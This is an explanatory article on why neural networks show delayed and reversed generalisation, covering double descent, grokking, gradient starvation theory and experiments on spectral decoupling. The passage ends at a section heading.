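# Gradient starvation and early stopping as explanations of delayed and reversed generalisation in neural networks

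## What are delayed and reversed generalisation?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Generalisation is success on examples outside that set. In the textbook account, a network at first improves on both training examples and new ones, and after some point improves only on the training examples. In delayed generalisation, by contrast, the network answers nearly all its training examples correctly long before it does well on new ones. In reversed generalisation, the network gets worse on new examples after it had been getting better, and sometimes recovers. An extreme delay is usually called grokking, and the best-known reversal is epoch-wise double descent. Both make it harder to decide when to stop training, because the usual guide, the error on held-out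 examples, can be misleading.

### How a network learns

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) stands for the weights at training step t, L for the loss averaged over the n training examples, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate. Most practitioners compute each step from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step separately for each weight. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

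Two loss functions come up constantly. Squared error is the squared difference between output and label, and theorists favour it because it lets them solve the training dynamics of a linear model exactly. Cross-entropy, the normal choice for classification, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the network has classified every training example correctly, though the gradient gets smaller and smaller. Confident mistakes have a large loss (4.6 at p = 0.01), so the loss on new examples can rise while the share of correct answers stays the same.

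Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong of examples kept out of training. Accuracy is one minus the error. Many experimenters also set aside validation examples, which they use to check the network during training.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the data that the network can use to predict the label, such as fur texture in a photograph of a cat. Its strength is how large or how frequent it is in the training data, and gradient descent learns stronger features faster. In a linear model with squared error, a feature twice as large is learned four times as fast. A pattern that occurs in one example out of a hundred contributes to the averaged gradient only through that example, so the network learns it slowly. Strength does not depend on whether a feature is worth learning. A core feature predicts the label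 on both training data and new data. A nuisance feature, such as an accidental speck in one picture, is unrelated to the label, but the network can still use it to fit that picture.

Nuisance features matter most when there is label noise, which means that some training labels are wrong or randomly perturbed. Most collected data contains some noise, and experimenters often add more on purpose. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example, including those with wrong labels, and large networks can usually do this. Weight decay and early stopping are standard ways to limit this fitting. Weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so weights shrink unless the gradient maintains them. Early stopping ends training, or selects a saved checkpoint, before the training loss has converged, usually at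 the point of lowest validation error.

The classical argument for early stopping rests on bias and variance. If the same network were trained on many training sets drawn from one source, bias would be the error of the average prediction, and variance would be how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Under squared error, the expected test error is the sum of a bias term, a variance term and σ², the variance of the label noise, which no model can remove. According to the intuition behind the older theory of early stopping, as Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) summarise it in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, each training step lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the best place to stop is partway through training.

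### Four test curves

The trade-off between bias and variance alone would always produce a U-shaped curve of test error against training time. Error would fall while the drop in bias dominates and rise once the increase in variance does. Networks do sometimes produce this curve, and early stopping at its minimum is then the right policy.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that a U-shaped test-error curve can be the first part of a longer curve. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label. The networks differed only in width and trained for up to 4,000 epochs. In a narrow network, the test error fell throughout. In a medium one, which could only just fit the training set by the end, it traced the classical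 U. In a wide one, it fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Researchers already knew of model-wise double descent, a similar curve plotted against model size instead of training time. The second fall over training time was new, and it appeared with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule.

Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) later repeated this experiment in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*. They used the same network, data set, noise level and learning rate, but started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Test error fell until epoch 12, rose until epoch 41 and then fell again in a run of 1,000 epochs. Starting from trained weights made the first turn come earlier than is usual for this setting. In their experiments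 the second fall did not take the error below its first minimum, so stopping at epoch 12 would not have increased the final error. Nakkiran and colleagues did find cases, with 10% label noise, in which the final error was lower than the first minimum. Double descent alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to keep training.

Label noise seems nearly essential for the effect in these image experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues saw epoch-wise double descent only when they added label noise, although they saw model-wise double descent without it on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that the double descent in their example disappeared when they removed the noise.

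Grokking was discovered on a different kind of problem. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in the tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. There are 9,312 such equations, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about order or size, so it could learn the structure only from how the symbols combined. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near one million.

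Power and colleagues found that the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. It was long when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the time they allowed; with more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. For products of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. Weight decay more than halved the data required compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. Delayed generalisation can also occur without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run on division. Delays can be much shorter, too. In an example run in Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), *A Survey on Grokking*, training loss is near zero within 1,000 epochs,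 while test accuracy starts to climb at around 4,000 and levels off by 8,000.

Grokking and double descent are easier to tell apart in accuracy than in loss. In the division run, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, which Power and colleagues described as a double descent. Grokking differs mainly in the timing and size of the change. In the image experiments, the test error peaks around the time the network fits its training set, when test accuracy is already well above chance. In grokking, validation accuracy rises from near chance to near perfect long after the network has fitted its training set.

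The remaining curve is late collapse, in which test accuracy falls after grokking while training accuracy stays high. Prakash and Martin first reported it in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), and call it anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). They saw it when they trained a small network on handwritten digits for about ten times longer than it took to reach its best accuracy.

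Chou and colleagues point out that clean and extreme forms of grokking and double descent do not typically arise in real-world training. Researchers induce them deliberately, with added label noise, unusually little data or altered learning speeds. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a similar point about model-wise double descent, which generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models and vision transformers. A good explanation should therefore show why these curves appear under special conditions but not typically in ordinary training.

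### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues offered the first explanation of epoch-wise double descent along with the observation. Their idea was that training longer is like using a bigger model. To make this precise they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { m : E[training error of T on m examples] ≤ ε }

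E is the average over random training sets of size m, and ε is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1. T is the whole training procedure, including the network, the optimiser and the number of steps. The same network therefore has a different complexity when trained for ten epochs than when trained for a thousand, and the longer run normally has the larger one.

They conjectured that raising the effective complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above n, the size of the actual training set, but may lower or raise the error when it is near n, in what they called the critical regime. During training, a wide network's effective complexity starts low, passes through the critical regime as the training error nears zero, and continues beyond it, so the test error falls, rises and falls again. A medium network ends its training inside the critical regime, so its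 test error traces only a U, and a narrow network never reaches that regime.

The intuition for why the critical regime is bad comes from model size. When a model is barely large enough to fit its data, there is in effect only one setting of the weights that does so, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger model has many settings that fit, and stochastic gradient descent tends to find one that fits the noise and still predicts well. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a plain-language summary of the work, says this happens "for reasons we don't yet understand". Applying this intuition to training time takes an extra argument, because the number of weights doesn't change during training. Heckel and Yilmaz argue that a limited number of training steps keeps the weights within a limited distance of their starting values, so a longer run gives access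 to a larger set of functions.

The hypothesis ties the three curves from narrow, medium and wide networks to one quantity, and it correctly predicts where the peak falls. When Nakkiran and colleagues changed the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule, the peak moved together with the point at which the network fitted its training set. But they had no principled way to choose ε and no formal definition of "well below" or "well above", and they did not know what determines the width of the critical regime. Test error may rise or fall inside that regime, so the hypothesis is compatible with many outcomes. It also treats complexity as a single quantity and does not describe what the network has learned at each stage. Heckel and Yilmaz later rejected it as an explanation of the epoch-wise curve, arguing that different parts of a network learn at different speeds.

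Their objection leads to two ideas. The first is that learning fast features may delay the learning of slow ones. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, attribute the second fall in test error to features that are informative but slow to learn. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, extend this explanation to grokking, where the network learns fast patterns that generalise poorly before slower ones that generalise well. A slow feature may be learned late simply because it is weak. Gradient starvation is the stronger claim that learning one feature shrinks the loss gradient the network needs to learn another. The second idea is that the right time to stop training depends on which features the network has already learned. If it has learned the core features and has only noise left to fit, stopping early is wise.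 If it has yet to learn a valuable slow feature, the common rule of stopping once validation error has failed to improve for a few epochs will, as Stephenson and Lee warn, probably end training after the first descent and before the second.

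## How does one feature starve another of gradient?

Under cross-entropy, an example that the network already classifies confidently has almost no influence on the next training step. To see why, take a task with two classes, label them y = +1 and y = −1, and let the network give each example a single output ŷ whose sign is its answer. The margin u = yŷ is positive when the answer is right, and the probability that the network gives to the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−u)), and its slope is

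d(loss)/du = −1/(1 + e^u) = −(1 − p)

An example's residual, α = 1 − p, is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. By the chain rule, the example's contribution to the gradient of every weight is this same α multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the example's margin. In a new network with outputs near zero, α is about 0.5 on every example. When p reaches 0.99, α is 0.01.

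An example's residual depends on its total margin, regardless of which features produced it. Suppose a linear classifier recognises cats from fur texture (feature 1) and ear shape (feature 2), and has so far learned only fur. Once fur alone gives a photograph a margin of 4.6, its residual is 0.01, and it changes the ear weight fifty times more slowly than at the start. Ear shape is as informative as before, but photographs that show both features now produce almost no gradient. A photograph with visible ears and no visible fur would still have a residual of 0.5. Starvation therefore requires the two features to occur in the same examples.

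### A rare feature beside a common one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into a bound for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The paper assumes that inputs from the same class have positive inner products, that inputs from different classes do not, and that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class. Under these strong assumptions, training on one class does not change the other class's units, so the analysis only needs to follow one class.

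Every example of that class carries feature 1, and a share f of them also carries feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Take both features to have length one, and let a hidden unit have weight a on feature 1, weight b on feature 2 and output weight v. An example with feature 1 alone has margin va, and an example with both has margin v(a + b). With very small steps, gradient descent gives

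da/dt = f · v/(1 + e^(v(a+b))) + (1 − f) · v/(1 + e^(va))

db/dt = f · v/(1 + e^(v(a+b)))

Examples that carry both features increase both weights, but the rest increase only a. Starvation occurs because a larger a increases the denominator in the second equation, which slows the growth of b.

The bound takes a few lines. Since b is positive, the residual of an example with feature 1 alone is at least as large as that of an example with both. The second term of da/dt is therefore at least (1 − f)/f times db/dt, and adding the first term gives da/dt ≥ (1/f) · db/dt. So b grows at most f times as fast as a. If b starts no larger than f · a, it stays that way. Now stop training when the network is 1 − δ confident on every example of the class. The least confident examples carry only feature 1, so at that moment va = log((1 − δ)/δ). An example with feature 2 alone has margin vb, which is at most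 f · va, and the network's confidence on it is at most

1 / (1 + exp(−f · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

Put another way, the odds that feature 2 alone can produce are at most the odds from feature 1 raised to the power f. For f = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, log(9999) is 9.21, a tenth of that is 0.921, and the bound is 1/(1 + e^(−0.921)), or about 72%. The network is 99.99% sure of its training examples and at most 72% sure when it sees a feature that never occurs outside the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tabulate the bound for two stopping points:

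| Confidence when training stops | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

Some of this gap is due to rarity alone, because a feature in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates. The same work shows that when a hidden unit learns a single pattern by itself, the pattern's frequency affects only the speed of learning, so a pattern ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly. On its own, the rare pattern would therefore reach about 99.8% confidence in the time that a pattern present in every example takes to reach 99.99%. Alongside feature 1 it reaches at most 72%, so most of the shortfall comes from starvation.

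The condition on the starting weights slightly favours feature 1. An appendix drops this condition, which introduces an extra term that is small when the initial weights are small. The bound also rises towards 100% as δ shrinks, so the network could still learn feature 2 eventually, though this could take an extremely long time. At f = 0.1, the bound permits 99% confidence in feature 2 only after feature 1 produces a margin of 46, and under cross-entropy margins grow only about as fast as the logarithm of training time.

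### Coupled features in a linearised network

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) looked for a more general account, in which features can overlap to any degree and differ in strength for any reason. Their motivating case was a two-layer network trained on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network classified by horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Weight decay, other common regularisers and longer training did not change this.

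Their theory starts by linearising the network. In a very wide network the weights barely move from their initial values, so the outputs on the n training examples are approximately

ŷ = Φθ

where θ is the change in the weights since the start of training and ŷ the change in the outputs. The matrix Φ has a row for each example and a column for each weight, and its entries are the initial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a model that was linear to begin with, Φ is just the data.

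The next step defines the features. Multiply each row of Φ by its example's label, which is what the diagonal matrix Y does, and take the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into orthogonal directions:

YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature. The diagonal entry s_j of S is the strength of feature j, and the entry U_ij is the amount of feature j in example i. The network's response to the features is z = S Vᵀθ, and the margin of example i is the sum of U_ij z_j over the features. These features are mathematical directions that need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as fur or ears.

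Training minimises the cross-entropy summed over the examples, plus the weight-decay penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². In terms of the responses, this penalty is (λ/2) Σ z_j²/s_j², so a given response to a strong feature adds less to the penalty than the same response to a weak one.

Cross-entropy has no closed-form solution, so Pezeshki and colleagues move to an equivalent problem, called the dual, whose unknowns are the residuals. For any α between 0 and 1,

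log(1 + e^(−u)) ≥ H(α) − αu, where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

and the two sides are equal exactly when α is the example's residual. With the right-hand side in place of the loss, the best weights for given residuals are θ = (1/λ)ΦᵀYα. Each example pushes the weights in its own direction, in proportion to its residual. Substituting these weights leaves a problem in the residuals alone, and gradient ascent on it gives

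dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ) Σ_k K_ik α_k ], with K = U S² Uᵀ

The logarithm is the margin at which example i would have residual α_i. The sum is the margin that the current residuals produce through the weights. When the two agree, the system is at rest, and the response to feature j is

z_j* = (s_j²/λ) Σ_i U_ij α_i*

This equation explains the cat example. Strengthening feature 1 increases the response to it, which raises the margins and lowers the residuals of the examples that contain it. If those examples also contain feature 2, the sum that determines the response to feature 2 shrinks. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

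To prove that this happens, they take two features with a small coupling c. Example 1 contains √(1 − c²) of feature 1 and −c of feature 2, while example 2 contains c of feature 1 and √(1 − c²) of feature 2. Multiplying out K gives the term that connects the two residuals:

K₁₂ = c √(1 − c²) (s₁² − s₂²)

The term vanishes when c = 0, meaning each example contains only one feature, or when the strengths are equal. The residuals then evolve independently, and a slightly simplified version of the equation has an exact solution. Pezeshki and colleagues expand around c = 0 to prove that dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative whenever c is positive and feature 1 is stronger.

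They checked the result on two data points with c = 0.6, which is not especially small, holding s₂ at 2 and raising s₁ from 2 to 6. The response to feature 2 fell as s₁ rose. The theorem establishes the direction of this effect, but its size depends on the weight decay and can be modest. With λ = 1, minimising the loss directly gives a response to feature 2 of 0.21 at s₁ = 2, 0.19 at s₁ = 4 and 0.16 at s₁ = 6, while the response to feature 1 grows from 1.5 to 3.6.

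The proof assumes a very wide network that stays close to its linear approximation, two classes, two features and a small coupling. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to more features, taken in pairs. The sign of the coupling also matters, because the derivative in their formula is proportional to −c. It would be positive if feature 1 counted against the correct label in the example that depends on feature 2. The theorem also requires some weight decay, though little compared with the squared strengths. Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no finite minimum on separable data, so the final response z* does not exist.

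Starvation also depends on the loss. In a linearised network trained with squared error, the orthogonal directions evolve independently, so a weak direction is learned slowly, but the other directions don't starve it. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this is why some networks trained with squared error are more robust.

### Slower learning or a smaller final response

Starvation means different things in the two accounts. In the bound of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the network has learned too little about feature 2 when training stops, and it might learn more if training continued. In the theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues, the response to feature 2 is smaller at the final optimum, where more training cannot help. Their theorem also does not establish timing, because the dual equations are guaranteed to reach the same solution as gradient descent but not to follow the same path.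 An explanation of delayed generalisation needs the first meaning, because a feature that the network never recovers cannot produce a late rise in test accuracy.

Later theory supports a delay in learning the weaker feature when the stronger one sometimes predicts the wrong label. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies a complex core feature that always determines the label and a simpler spurious feature that agrees with it in a share r of the examples. If the network has learned only the spurious feature, and has minimised cross-entropy with it, its probability for the correct label is r where the spurious feature is right and 1 − r where it is wrong. The average residual is then r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r), compared with 1/2 at the start, so the gradient for the core feature has shrunk to 4r(1 − r) of its initial size, which is 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99.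 The core feature still gets some gradient, and in the paper's experiments on synthetic data the network eventually fitted it perfectly, even at r = 0.99.

This calculation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network without linearising it. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal, and the third value is the spurious feature. Early in training, the network learns both features at exponential rates. Each step also adds a small amount that does not depend on how much the network has already learned about the feature, and this amount is roughly √d times smaller for the core feature. The core feature therefore falls behind, but it is not yet starved. Starvation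 begins once the spurious feature has produced a large margin γ on typical examples, because the growth of the core feature is then multiplied by e^(−γ). If the share of exceptions, 1 − r, shrinks fast enough as d grows, the network ends up right on nearly all examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all the others. This remains true even after as many steps as the network would need to learn the core feature by itself.

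When the share of exceptions stays fixed, the core feature can catch up. In a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that it overtakes the spurious feature after a time, measured in units of 1/η steps, of

τ* = log(√γ* / w₀) / (2r(1 − r)γ*), with γ* = log(r/(1 − r))

where w₀ is the initial size of the core feature's weight. Going from r = 0.9 to r = 0.99 makes the wait about five times as long, and going to r = 0.999 makes it about thirty times as long. They confirmed by simulation that the full network can learn the core feature when exceptions are common enough, but they have not proved it.

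Both of these analyses draw fresh examples at every step. With a finite training set, the delay can become permanent, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show with a linear classifier in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their data, one coordinate, the core feature, always equals the label. A second, spurious coordinate is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 coordinates are random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 training examples. On test data where the spurious coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40% and had not risen above chance after 50,000 epochs. The classifier had used the spurious coordinate for most examples and fitted the exceptions with the noise. Fitting the exceptions removed their gradient too, although they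 were the examples from which the classifier could best have learned the core feature.

Puli and colleagues attribute this failure to where training ends rather than to the order in which the classifier learns. On separable data, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A large spurious feature needs only a small weight, and with enough noise coordinates, small weights on the noise can fit the exceptions. They prove that, under these conditions, the max-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, even when the classifier has fewer weights than examples. The rare-feature example above has a similar endpoint if the classifier is linear. Feature 1 alone is enough to give every example the required margin, so the max-margin solution puts no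 weight on feature 2. The weight b keeps growing but becomes negligible relative to a.

However, networks trained for a finite time can neglect a core feature for reasons that the final optimum does not capture. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) built an image data set in which a spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, and a second version in which they repeated examples so that it agreed more often. Repeating an example adds no new constraint, so the max-margin solution is the same for both. Gradient descent nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature in the second version.

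### How starvation can prevent overfitting

Starvation is harmful only if the starved feature was worth learning. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why large networks generalise well, because a network that learns the common features first tends not to learn the peculiarities of single examples. For instance, a speck that appears in one photograph out of a thousand has f = 0.001. Under their bound, if training stops at 99.99% confidence, the speck alone can bring the network to at most 50.2% confidence. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise conjecture that starvation acts as a regulariser when training and test data share the same dominant features.

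One thought experiment illustrates the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit every game in the book by learning to follow the arrows. Almost no gradient then remains for learning chess, although the book contains all the information the network would need. This does harm if the network later faces games without arrows.

Wrong labels weaken the protection. If the core feature makes the network 99% confident in the true class of a mislabelled photograph, the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01, and the residual is 0.99. The photograph then produces 99 times as much gradient as a correctly labelled one at the same confidence. That gradient pushes the network to fit the wrong label using whatever features remain, usually nuisance features. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, examples that contradicted the spurious feature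 had the same effect, although their labels were correct.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues use their equations to derive a remedy. In the dual dynamics, the features interact through K = U S² Uᵀ, and they do so because the strengths in S² are unequal. Spectral decoupling removes the strengths by penalising the network's outputs instead of its weights:

loss = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−u_i)) + (μ/2)‖ŷ‖²

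μ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying the outputs by labels of ±1 does not change their norm, and neither does the rotation U, so ‖ŷ‖² = ‖S Vᵀθ‖² = Σ z_j². Weight decay penalises each response by z_j²/s_j², which favours strong features, whereas the new penalty weights z_j² equally for every feature.

Repeating the earlier steps, the best weights for given residuals are now θ = (1/μ) V S⁻² Vᵀ ΦᵀYα. The factor S⁻² carries through to the margins, where U S² Uᵀ becomes U S² S⁻² Uᵀ. This is the identity matrix, provided that Φ has as many independent directions as there are examples. The dynamics reduce to

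dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/μ ]

The residual of one example no longer depends on any other. With two features, the cancelled term is the off-diagonal entry c √(1 − c²)(s₁² − s₂²). The cancellation is exact for any amount of coupling, whereas the starvation theorem assumes that c is small. In the check with two data points, a penalty of μ = 0.25 keeps the responses at 1.46 and 0.21 however strong feature 1 becomes.

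There is also an intuitive reason to expect the penalty to help. A network can reduce the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option also raises the outputs on all the other examples with the familiar feature, which increases the penalty.

Every residual now satisfies the same equation, so every example ends with the same margin u*, and the response to feature j is u* Σ_i U_ij. This sum measures how consistently the feature points to the correct label across the training examples, so the feature's strength no longer matters. The network therefore still responds to a spurious feature that is right most of the time, but spectral decoupling prevents its confidence based on that feature from growing without limit while other features are underused.

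Puli and colleagues agree that spectral decoupling works but dispute the theory behind it. The starvation theorem assumes that different examples overlap only slightly, and their linear task violates this. When the spurious coordinate agrees with the label in two examples, their label-adjusted inner product is typically about 101, compared with a squared length of about 399 for each. The exact cancellation also fails in this task, because there are 1,000 examples and only 300 weights. Spectral decoupling still brought the classifier to 100% test accuracy, which Puli and colleagues attribute to equal margins. Any weight on the spurious coordinate gives larger margins to examples where that coordinate agrees with the label than to examples where it disagrees, and with fewer weights than examples, the noise cannot even out the difference. They prove that in this task only the core feature can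 give every example the same margin, so a penalty that favours equal margins leads the classifier to use that feature.

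## Do real networks starve weaker features, and can it be prevented?

Experimenters usually look for starvation by adding a strong feature to the training data, then removing or reversing it in the test data. If accuracy then falls sharply, the network was not relying on the weaker features, although it could have learned them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this by brightening every dog photograph and darkening every cat photograph, then training a standard deep network on them. The network classified 100% of the altered photographs correctly, including those kept out of training, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and body shapes were still visible in the training photographs, and the researchers concluded that brightness had starved these features.

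### The original tests of spectral decoupling

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy training with spectral decoupling, their remedy, which penalises the squared size of the outputs. They did not keep the networks close to the linear approximation, so the experiments also test whether the theory is useful outside it.

On the two interlocking crescents, the network no longer relied on horizontal position alone. With spectral decoupling it learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents and stayed farther from the points. The remaining experiments used images:

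| Data | Difficulty at test time | Cross-entropy | With spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small adversarial changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | small adversarial changes | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST | colour usually points to the wrong label | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA | accuracy on the worst group only | 40.35% | 83.24% |

An adversarial change is a slight alteration of the pixels, chosen to make the network misclassify the picture. The attack used here repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures the two networks did equally well, at 92.8% and 92.9%, so the robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The link to starvation is indirect, because nobody identified a strong or a weak feature in these pictures, and the argument assumes that a network using more features will have a boundary farther from its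 data. The penalty might also have made the gradient less useful to the attacker without moving the boundary much. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the size of the penalty using the average of the accuracies on ordinary and attacked pictures.

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The network must tell 0–4 from 5–9, and 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. With spectral decoupling, the network came fairly close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. It also matched invariant risk minimisation (67.1%) and risk extrapolation (68.7%), two methods that need to know which training set each example came from. But the experimenters tuned all these methods on the test environment, which a practitioner could not do. For spectral decoupling, this included choosing to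 switch on the penalty at step 450. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ordinary overfitting began at the same step, so a practitioner might be able to find that step without the test data. They present the result only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

CelebA contains 162,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to classify hair as blond or dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set, so a network that associates blond hair with women can do well on average while failing on them. Spectral decoupling more than doubled accuracy on this group but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Pezeshki and colleagues modified the penalty to (μ/2)(ŷ − γ)², which pulls outputs towards a target γ instead of zero. Each class had its own μ and γ, and they chose these four constants to give the best worst-group accuracy. This tuning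 required group labels, although the training loss did not. Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%.

### Unused, outvoted or starved?

Poor accuracy without the strong feature shows that the network makes little use of the weak one, but the cause need not be a vanishing gradient. A network can fail on Colored MNIST without any starvation, because relying on colour is the best policy for the training data. Colour agrees with the recorded label about 85% of the time in the pooled training sets, whereas digit shape agrees only 75% of the time because some labels are wrong. A classifier fitted exactly to these statistics would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score about 10% on the test set.

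The ordinary network had probably also learned something about shape, since it scored 23.7% and colour alone would have given it about 10%. Another test by Pezeshki and colleagues, which erased the digits and left only the misleading colour, also suggests this. Accuracy fell to 9.4% both with and without spectral decoupling, so both networks had learned the colour. The ordinary network was completely certain of its answers (its predictions had an entropy of 0.00), while the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less certain (0.41). When the digit was present, its shape could override the colour in the network with spectral decoupling but seldom in the ordinary one. Brightness may likewise have overridden shape in the cat and dog pictures, at least partly.

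To establish starvation, an experimenter would have to measure the gradient itself. They would first find the direction in the weights through which the network responds to the weak feature, and record how much gradient each group of examples contributes along it. Under starvation, this gradient should shrink on examples that contain both features while the weak one is still unlearned, and stay large on any examples that contain only the weak one. The experimenter would then reweight the examples to cancel the fall in their residuals. If starvation was the cause, the network should now learn the weak feature about as fast as it does when the strong one is absent. If learning remained slow, there would have to be some other cause.

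The published experiments did not do this, but Pezeshki and colleagues tracked the responses to two features in the crescent task. Once a straight line could separate the points, the response to one feature grew and the response to the other shrank. Spectral decoupling reversed this. These results match their theory, but they come from a toy problem and measure responses instead of gradients.

### A later test of the remedy

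Puli and colleagues tested spectral decoupling again on CelebA and on two other data sets. Waterbirds contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against a matching background of water or land. CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and the label correlates with mentions of particular demographic groups. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, first with group labels in the validation set and then without them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs:

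| Training and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, group labels for tuning | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, group labels for tuning | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, no group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, no group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped in every case, by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is good evidence that it works beyond the original experiments, though Puli and colleagues used only two runs and again let the constants differ between classes. The gain on CelebA is much smaller than the original 43 points, mainly because the baseline is better. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted the result of ordinary training there by more than 20 points, so a large part of the original improvement was available without a new penalty.

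The best ordinary network on CelebA came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 both on the examples that the spurious feature classifies correctly and on the rest. Puli and colleagues explain the network's performance by their theory that equal margins protect against spurious features, and suggest that unstable training kept the margins from growing. Gradient starvation is equally consistent with the result. If every example had a loss of 0.4, the network would give the correct label a probability of 0.67, leaving a third of the maximum gradient for learning other features.

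Puli and colleagues also designed three other losses that discourage large margins but don't rely on the decoupling argument. With group labels for tuning, these reached 79–83% on CelebA, 76–79% on Waterbirds and 68–70% on CivilComments. That is close to spectral decoupling on CelebA and CivilComments and slightly behind it on Waterbirds, so exact decoupling is evidently not necessary. But limiting confidence both evens out the margins and preserves the residuals, and the comparison doesn't show which of these effects matters. Spectral decoupling also clearly outperformed two methods that train a second network to correct the first on Waterbirds, and roughly matched the better of them on CelebA and CivilComments.

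### Simple features and easily extracted features

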